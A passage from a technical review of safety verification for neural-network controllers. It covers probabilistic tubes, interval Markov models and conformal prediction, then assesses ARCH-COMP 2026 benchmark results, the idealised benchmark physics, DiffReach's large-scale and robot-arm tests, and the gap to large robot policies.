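|---|---|---|
| x⁺ = 0.2x + w | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| x⁺ = 0.99x + w, after 50 steps | 17 | 2.4 |

The tighter bound assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent and therefore partly cancel. Wind that blows from the same side for a whole run violates this assumption. If w is drawn once at random and stays the same for all 50 steps, the final distance in the second loop has a standard deviation of about 3.95, and more than half of all runs end outside the supposed 99.9% bound of 2.4. The bound of 17 remains valid because adding up failure probabilities does not require independence, and the bounded-disturbance calculation already allows every disturbance to push in the same direction.

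### Probabilistic tubes and set erosion

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, turn this idea into a general method for nonlinear plants. Their model has both kinds of uncertainty, a bounded disturbance d without probabilities and random noise w:

x⁺ = f(x, d) + w.

The method, which they call set erosion, proceeds as follows.

1. Remove the random noise but keep the bounded disturbance.
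2. Calculate a radius r for each step such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noisy run stays within r of its noise-free partner at every step up to the horizon. The partner has the same starting state and the same bounded disturbances.
3. Shrink the safe set by r on all sides.
4. Prove by any sound method that the noise-free model never leaves the shrunken set.

The noisy system then stays in the original safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Checking that the noise-free system stays in the shrunken safe set is an ordinary verification problem, so existing set-propagation tools can solve it. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) enlarges the noise-free reachable set by the radius instead of shrinking the safe set.

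For one state variable and a horizon of T steps, the radius at step t is

r = s√(2 ln(2T/δ)), where s² = σ²(1 − L²ᵗ)/(1 − L²).

Here σ bounds the spread of the noise, and L is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state. The formula holds for all zero-mean sub-Gaussian noise, which is roughly noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For the running example with δ = 0.001, it gives about 0.49, slightly more than the 0.44 for exactly normal noise.

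The radius grows slowly as the permitted failure probability δ shrinks, from 0.49 at δ = 10⁻³ to 0.73 at δ = 10⁻⁹. But a probability that small depends entirely on the extreme tail of the noise, which an engineer can hardly check. A gust that occurs once in a hundred million steps probably won't appear in any recording, yet it could account for most of the true failure probability.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a unicycle that has to avoid three obstacles despite normally distributed noise and a bounded disturbance to its turning rate. They used a barrier function to prove that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. None of 20,000 simulated runs hit an obstacle.

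In continuous time, adding up failure probabilities does not work, because there are infinitely many moments at which a run could leave the tube. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) solves this with a function that increases with the distance between the noisy run and its noise-free partner. The paper limits how fast the function's expected value can grow, then uses Doob's inequality, a standard result, to bound the probability that the function ever exceeds a given threshold during the run. This bound gives a radius for the whole tube.

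For control loops in which neighbouring runs converge, this radius is far too large early in a long run. Dividing the time into short intervals fixes this: one bounds the distance at the end of each interval and the additional movement within it, then adds up the failure probabilities. In one example with a horizon of 10 time units and intervals of 0.05, this replaces a factor of about 148 in the bound with terms that add up to about 3.3.

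With this tube and ordinary reachable sets, Liu and colleagues verified that a unicycle moving among three obstacles stays safe for five seconds with a probability of at least 99.9%. All 5,000 simulated runs were safe. If the runs are independent, that sample alone would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.06% of runs fail. The proof's guarantee holds for every starting state in the permitted set and every sequence of bounded disturbances, while the simulation result applies only to the way the researchers chose the starting states and disturbances.

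A tight radius also matters for designing controllers. For a chain of three masses connected by springs, an earlier, looser radius left no feasible controller for any failure probability below 4%. With the new radius, the same design method found a controller at 0.2%, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the constraints.

None of these examples has a neural controller. The theory permits one, since f can stand for the whole closed loop, but the user then needs a good value for L. In the running example, the true value is 0.2, but an engineer who knows only separate limits for the plant and the network has to use 2.2, as in the black-box example. With a horizon of five steps and δ = 0.001, the formula then gives a radius of about 11 at the last step, compared with 0.44 for the true value. Losing the link between state and command therefore enlarges the radius in the probabilistic calculation,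 just as it enlarges the sets in ordinary set propagation.

### Interval Markov models

Set erosion uses one radius for all runs. An interval Markov model instead tracks how probability moves between regions of the state space, which can give a more detailed answer.

1. It divides the safe set into cells and treats everything outside as a single failure cell.
2. For each pair of cells, it finds the smallest and largest probability that a run moves from the first to the second in one step, over all states in the first cell.
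3. Working backward from the last step, it calculates the largest failure probability that is consistent with all these limits.

Suppose the stochastic running example starts within ±0.25 and fails if the state ever leaves (−0.5, 0.5). If the whole safe set is one cell, the worst state is near the edge, where the noise-free next state is 0.1. Failure from there requires a disturbance larger than about four standard deviations, which has probability of about 0.00003. Over 50 steps, the failure probability is at most 0.0016.

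The safe set can be divided into an inner cell, with |x| below 0.25, and an outer cell. In one step, a run in the inner cell fails with probability at most 0.0000034 and moves to the outer cell with probability at most 0.024. A run in the outer cell fails in one step with probability at most 0.00003 and stays there with probability at most 0.067. Combining these limits over 50 steps gives a failure probability of at most about 0.0002. The true value is about 0.00005, and smaller cells would bring the bound closer to it.

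If the loop contains a neural controller or a learned model of the plant, no simple formula gives the worst state in a cell. The program can instead use the network bounds from set propagation to enclose the cell's noise-free next states, then find the largest and smallest transition probabilities over that enclosure. This makes set propagation one part of a probabilistic proof. Errors do not build up in the shape of a reachable set, but the program loses a run's exact position within its cell at every step.

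This method requires a known noise distribution, or at least limits on it, and the noise at each step must be independent of everything before it. Otherwise the current cell does not determine the limits on the next move. A gust that lasts several steps violates this requirement unless the engineer adds the wind as a state variable, which multiplies the number of cells, and that number already grows exponentially with the number of variables. Manganaris and colleagues describe discrete models of robots in general as prone to combinatorial explosion.

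### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Xu and colleagues used to check their tracking controllers, requires neither the plant's equations nor a formula for the noise. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a score for each run, for example the largest distance from the noise-free run over 50 steps.
2. The engineer records n runs of a simulator or a real machine, each with an independent starting state and independent noise, and sorts their scores.
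3. The score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, becomes the bound for new runs.

With 999 runs and δ = 0.001, the bound is the largest of the 999 scores. If a new run comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run exceeds the bound with probability at most 1 in 1,000. In the running example, the largest of 999 scores would typically be about 0.44, which agrees with the calculated radius even though the method uses no information about the noise distribution.

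An engineer can use the result as the radius in set erosion without needing a Lipschitz constant, which is often the hardest input to obtain for a neural controller. The set-propagation part of the proof still covers every starting state of the noise-free model, but the probabilistic part applies only to a new run whose starting state comes from the sampled distribution. A 99.9% guarantee can be correct even if one run in 2,000 starts in a small region where the noise always causes a crash, so it doesn't protect a user who starts the machine there.

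The 99.9% is also an average over all the samples the engineer might have collected, so an unrepresentative sample can lead to a higher failure rate. More runs reduce this risk. Meeting a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion runs, whereas set erosion can meet it by calculation if its assumptions about the noise are right.

Above all, the distribution must not change after the engineer has collected the sample. If the noise in the running example doubled, perhaps because the machine moved from a smooth floor to a rough one, nearly four in five runs would leave the tube of radius 0.44 within 50 steps, even though the sample and the calculation were correct. Retraining the controller can also invalidate the sample, just as it can invalidate recordings of the plant. Manganaris and colleagues regard probabilistic extensions of reachability analysis as particularly suitable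 for unstructured environments, where certainty about future events is almost never achievable, but a fixed distribution is also hardest to justify in those environments.

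## How large and how realistic the demonstrations have been

Manganaris and colleagues write in their survey that successful demonstrations of set propagation have mostly been limited to small, simulated robotic domains. The most complete record for checking this claim is the yearly neural-controller competition in ARCH-COMP, a group of friendly competitions that accompany a workshop on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems. Many of the earlier examples came from this competition.

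The organisers do not rank the tools. Participants agree on the benchmarks in an open online forum. Each benchmark consists of plant equations, one or more trained controllers, a starting set and a specification. Each tool's developers choose its settings for every benchmark, including how finely to split the starting set, and all the tools run on the same server. The reported times are therefore comparable, but they exclude the time spent finding good settings. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on benchmarks took compromises, which may favour some tools over others.

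### The 2026 results

In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. They compute their commands from the exact state of the plant, so no benchmark includes a camera or any other imperfect sensor.

Some benchmarks have several versions, for a total of 23 cases. The table omits the eight VerticalCAS cases discussed earlier. V means verified, F means falsified, ? means unknown, and a dash means the tool reported no result. immrax analyses continuous feedback, so its verdicts are for a slightly different control loop.

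| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | Not given | 20 | V | V | V | F |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 3, widths not given | 20 | V | V | V | – |
| TORA, two smooth controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | V | V | V | V |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | V | V | V | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | V | V | ? | – |
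| Navigation, set-trained controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | V | V | V | V |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | Not given | 20 | ? | V | V | – |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | Not given | 20 | F | F | F | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | ? | – | ? | – |
| CartPole | 4 | Not given | 500 | V, smaller starting set | ? | – | – |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | V | V | V | V |
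| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | V | V | V | Inconsistent |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | V | V | ? | – |
| Airplane | 12 | Not given | 20 | F | F | F | – |

At least one tool settled 21 of the 23 cases, if the simplified versions of VerticalCAS count. In 18 of those 21, the fastest tool took less than ten seconds. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty within this suite, because the two unsettled cases, docking and CartPole, have only four each, whereas CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds.

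The quadrotor is also the only 12-variable system that any tool proved safe. Three tools falsified the airplane benchmark, which is much easier than proving a system safe. JuliaReach, for example, followed a single run from the highest permitted value of each variable, and the airplane left its permitted range within seven control periods. This result gives little evidence about whether the tools could enclose all the runs of a 12-variable system.

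### The hard cases

Over a five-second horizon, the quadrotor must reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities may each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while its angles and turning rates start at exactly 0. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved this property, CROWN-Reach by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only after its developers narrowed each starting interval by a factor of 100, to ±0.004. Because six variables are uncertain, this reduced the volume of the starting set to 10⁻¹² of the original. If the positions are in metres, the smaller starting region is eight millimetres wide, narrower than the uncertainty of a localisation system accurate to a few centimetres.

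In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one under a speed limit that becomes stricter as the distance between them shrinks. The plant is linear, which is the easiest kind for set propagation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, because the speed limit is a nonlinear function of position and velocity:

√(vₓ² + vᵧ²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 √(sₓ² + sᵧ²).

Here s is the position relative to the other spacecraft and v is the velocity. A lack of margin probably contributes to the failed proof too. At the nearest permitted starting position, (70, 70), the speed limit is about 0.403. The fastest permitted start has a velocity of 0.28 in both directions, a speed of about 0.396. Some runs therefore begin within 2% of the limit, and even a small overestimate makes the proof fail.

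JuliaReach's results support this explanation. The tool could prove the property once its developers halved the starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to about 0.198. But margin cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's enclosure also grew explosively over the 40 seconds.

In CartPole, the controller must balance a pole on a cart and bring the cart to the middle of a rail. From the eighth to the tenth second, the cart's position and the pole's angle and turning rate must stay within 0.001 of their targets. The cart may start anywhere within 0.1 of the middle, so the enclosure of its position has to shrink by a factor of 100. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so there are 400 control periods before the targets apply and 500 in total. No other benchmark has more than 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the enclosures looser,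 since each control step can add to the overestimate.

CORA verified CartPole in 227 seconds after its developers cut the starting interval of every variable to 40% of its width. The reduced starting set has about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on what appears to be the same benchmark.

This difficulty matters for real machines, which often need fast control. The robot arm in Liu and colleagues' conformance study took a reading every four milliseconds. If a neural controller updated its command at each reading, verifying ten seconds of operation would require propagating sets through the network 2,500 times.

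The double pendulum is difficult to verify even over a single second. For the first controller, CROWN-Reach needed 225 pieces and 67 seconds, and JuliaReach needed 72 pieces and 14 minutes. CORA could not verify it.

### Idealised physics

The benchmark equations leave out much of what makes the corresponding machines hard to control. In the airplane benchmark, the mass, the three main moments of inertia and the acceleration of gravity all equal 1. The controller directly commands three forces and three turning moments. These commands include the aerodynamic forces, so the model has no separate equations for lift, drag or stall. It describes a rigid body that, unlike a real airplane, can push itself in any direction.

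These constants also simplify the mathematics. In a general rigid body, rotation about two axes produces an acceleration about the third, in proportion to the difference between two moments of inertia. For the pitch rate q, with p and r the other two turning rates, the equation is

I₂ q̇ = M₂ − (I₁ − I₃)pr,

where M₂ is the commanded moment and I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the moments of inertia. If all three equal 1, the product pr disappears and the equation becomes q̇ = M₂. The equations for the other two rates simplify in the same way. The benchmark therefore loses one of the main sources of nonlinearity in rotational motion, although the equations for the angles and velocities remain nonlinear.

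The quadrotor has more realistic constants, with a mass of 1.4 and ordinary gravity. But two of its moments of inertia are equal and the model sets the torque about its vertical axis to 0, so the yaw rate, one of the 12 state variables, stays at its initial value of 0. The model also omits air resistance and assumes that the commanded thrust and torques take effect immediately.

The two pendulum benchmarks set gravity to 1 and friction to 0. With a length of 0.5, the single pendulum falls as slowly as a real one almost five metres long. Without control, a small deviation from the upright position grows by a factor of about 4 in one second in this model. With normal gravity, the factor would be about 84. A proof for the real device would probably have to account for much faster growth between control updates.

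A benchmark with idealised constants can still be useful for comparing algorithms, because every tool analyses the same equations and a tool that fails on the slow pendulum is unlikely to succeed on a fast one. But success on these equations does not show that the tool could verify a controller for the machine the benchmark is named after.

### What improved between 2019 and 2026

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) describes the category's first edition, in which three tools, NNV, Sherlock and Verisig, attempted five problems. By 2024 the competition had grown to five tools and 12 benchmarks. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report better verification results than in the previous year and speed-ups of up to a factor of ten. They also added two benchmarks and modified the specifications of three others.

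Progress has since slowed. The 2025 and 2026 editions reused the 12 benchmarks from 2024. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions only slight improvements in the computation times of CORA and NNV on selected benchmarks. In 2026 the four returning tools produced essentially the same verdicts as the year before, and NNV, the last remaining of the three original tools, did not take part.

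The main improvement in 2026 was in JuliaReach's speed. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU controller, from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum, and from 16 to 7 seconds on the unicycle. The developers had rewritten their Taylor-model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower, so some of the gain may only recover lost speed. JuliaReach still did not resolve docking or the quadrotor, which suggests that precision was the obstacle on those benchmarks.

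### A real design and a real car

The ACAS Xu networks are a better test of practical relevance than most of the competition's controllers because they come from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Bak and Tran analysed them together with the flight equations and found collisions, even under favourable conditions.

An idealised model is less of a problem for such a negative result than for a proof of safety. If the analysis had found no collisions, sensor errors and delays could still have made the real aircraft unsafe, but a collision in the idealised model is already a reason to examine the design. Closed-loop verification can therefore help engineers even when the model is too simple for certifying the real aircraft.

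Ivanov and colleagues went beyond simulation and drove their verified controllers on a physical racing car, but some of the controllers crashed when the LiDAR behaved differently from its model.

### DiffReach: 72 dimensions and a robot arm

DiffReach, the tool for learned dynamics that Shen and Chou published in 2026, is the strongest apparent counterexample to the survey's claim. They report results on systems with up to 72 state variables and, in a separate experiment, on a physical robot arm.

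The 72-variable system is a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 12 variables each. Spring-like forces pull the quadrotors towards the centre of the swarm, which links their motions. The starting positions and velocities are uncertain by 0.05, and the analysis covers 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds. DiffReach took about 0.20 seconds to analyse the swarm on a graphics processor, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor.

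Shen and Chou compared the enclosure with the range of 100,000 simulated runs and found that it was, on average, 1.37 times as large in the position variables. The true overestimate may be smaller, because the samples probably miss the most extreme runs. The starting box has 36 uncertain variables and therefore about 69 billion corners, far more than 100,000 runs can cover.

This is good evidence that set propagation can handle many more plant variables than the competition includes. It is weaker evidence about neural controllers, because Shen and Chou do not describe a neural controller or a learned plant model in this test. The swarm also has a favourable structure, with six similar machines and a simple connection between them, and the horizon is short. The test measured the size of the enclosure, but a safety proof would also have to show that the quadrotors avoid obstacles or each other.

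A planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. It has fewer variables than the swarm, but each joint affects the motion of everything beyond it. After one second, DiffReach's range for the arm tip's position was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these factors to 1.53 and 1.44 and raised the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

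In the tests with neural controllers, longer horizons quickly become a problem. On a single quadrotor, Shen and Chou extended the analysis to five times the horizon of their main tests, and the computed set became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the ranges of three angles reduced this to 24%. Among the cases that stayed finite, the median enclosure at the longest horizon was 18.6 times as large as the sampled set when the ranges were not split, and 6.2 times as large when they were.

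### What DiffReach proves about the physical arm

In the hardware experiment, a Kuka arm pushes a T-shaped object to a target position while keeping it out of a forbidden region. The planning model has five state variables, which describe the object's position and orientation and the pusher's position. A network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons predicts the next state.

The arm uses set propagation while it moves, in the following loop.

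1. The planner proposes many possible sequences of pushes.
2. For each sequence, DiffReach computes the expected path and a reachable set that allows for bounded uncertainty in the current state.
3. The planner scores each sequence by its cost, with a penalty if the reachable set violates a safety constraint or grows too large.
4. The arm carries out the first few steps of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the new state.

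The planner runs about ten times per second, or five times if it also uses gradients to improve the best sequence. Reachability analysis therefore does not have to be an offline task that takes minutes or hours. In simulations with large disturbances, planning with reachable sets and specially trained models succeeded more often than ordinary planning.

Shen and Chou state that the certified guarantee holds "with respect to the learned dynamics", which the network learned from Pymunk, a two-dimensional physics simulator. As with any learned plant model, the proof extends to the real object only if someone also bounds the model's error, which Shen and Chou suggest users could do with conformal prediction, for example. The demonstration is evidence that the method is fast enough and can work in practice, but it does not prove that the physical object avoids the forbidden region.

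Safety also enters the planner's score as a penalty, so the planner can still choose an unsafe sequence if the penalty is too small or if every proposed sequence violates the constraint. Even if it finds a safe plan, there may not be one the next time it plans.

Pushing involves contact, which is difficult for set propagation. DiffReach uses one network to represent motion with and without contact, so it doesn't have to follow every possible contact separately. This makes the calculation manageable, but a smooth approximation may be least accurate when the pusher touches or leaves the object. Shen and Chou list contact-rich dynamics and long horizons among the remaining challenges and call their hardware evaluation qualitative.

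The quadrotor planner's learned model is even simpler. It contains only the three position coordinates, although the simulated quadrotor has 12 state variables. The planner's reachable sets therefore do not track tilt or turning rates, which affect how the quadrotor moves next.

### Whether the method or the benchmarks are the limit

The demonstrations may have been small either because set propagation fails on larger systems or because researchers have kept their test problems small. The competition provides evidence for both explanations.

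Small benchmarks are useful for a comparison that runs over several years. Sasaki and colleagues say they kept the suite unchanged because several benchmarks remain open and a stable suite lets researchers track progress. A proposed benchmark also has to work with several tools that accept different kinds of networks and equations, which can exclude problems that only one tool could attempt.

The short solution times suggest that the best tools can handle harder problems than the suite contains. If the fastest tool settles most cases in under ten seconds, those cases can't be used to find where it would fail. The controllers are also far smaller than networks that similar methods can analyse in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues call the network architectures fairly simple and ask for benchmarks with larger networks and richer plant dynamics. DiffReach's swarm is evidence that tools can also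 handle more plant variables than the suite includes.

Two problems in the deliberately small suite, docking and CartPole, remain unsolved even though each has only four state variables and exact, deterministic equations. Their difficulty comes from tight specifications, wide starting sets and repeated passes around the control loop. A more accurate model would not help with any of these.

GoTube, which took part in 2024, constructs a tube around the runs by solving a series of optimisation problems. Unlike the other tools, it guarantees only with a chosen level of confidence that the tube contains the runs. GoTube's developers say that it does not accumulate overestimates between time steps, and they name CartPole as a system it can handle. Their claim suggests that much of CartPole's difficulty for the other tools comes from having to compute a strict enclosure at every step.

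Researchers who can choose their own systems often choose small ones too. In their 2026 study of controllers that plan by gradient descent, Le and colleagues tested a planar quadrotor with six state variables and a cart with a pole, each for five seconds. They mention that data-driven optimal control has already landed quadrotors, controlled four-legged robots and made cars drift. Their own systems are much simpler, but even a plant with few variables can produce a very large verification problem. For the cart, the gradient with respect to a single command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

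According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), the network architecture, the system model and the complexity of the sets being analyzed limit where formal verification can be applied.

The benchmark suite therefore explains much of why the networks and state spaces in the record are so small, but less of why horizons are short, starting sets are narrow and splitting is needed, since these limits also appear in studies outside the competition. Most demonstrations have been small and simulated, as the survey says, but this record does not show that inaccurate or missing plant models are the main reason.

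### The distance to current robot policies

Judging by their layer sizes, the quadrotor controller in the competition has about 9,300 parameters and the docking controller has about 68,000. No tool has verified the docking controller for the full starting set. Manganaris and colleagues describe robot learning as moving towards foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data. These models can have billions of parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as the quadrotor controller.

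α,β-CROWN could handle an image classifier with 138 million parameters in VNN-COMP 2026, so the number of parameters is not necessarily the main obstacle. But that was for a single pass through the network, and a closed-loop proof may have to cover much wider sets of inputs in every control period.

The inputs differ even more. The competition's controllers receive at most 12 numbers, while a home robot may have to interpret camera images and spoken instructions. The camera-based proofs described earlier took hundreds of GPU-hours even for a braking car with two state variables, and they relied on a learned model of the camera.

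Deciding what a proof about such a robot should establish is also hard. The competition's specifications are mostly boxes that the state must reach or avoid. Manganaris and colleagues mention household assistants with open-ended goals. To verify one, an engineer would first have to turn instructions such as "tidy the kitchen" into precise conditions.

Engineers may not need to verify the largest network directly. A large model could plan the robot's path while a small controller computes the motor commands. DiffReach has a similar structure, in which a planner passes desired states and actions to a controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In such a system, set propagation could prove that the small controller keeps the robot close to the planned path, if the plant model covers the real robot's behavior. The proof would not show that the path itself is safe, so a separate check would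 have to reject a path that leads into a person.
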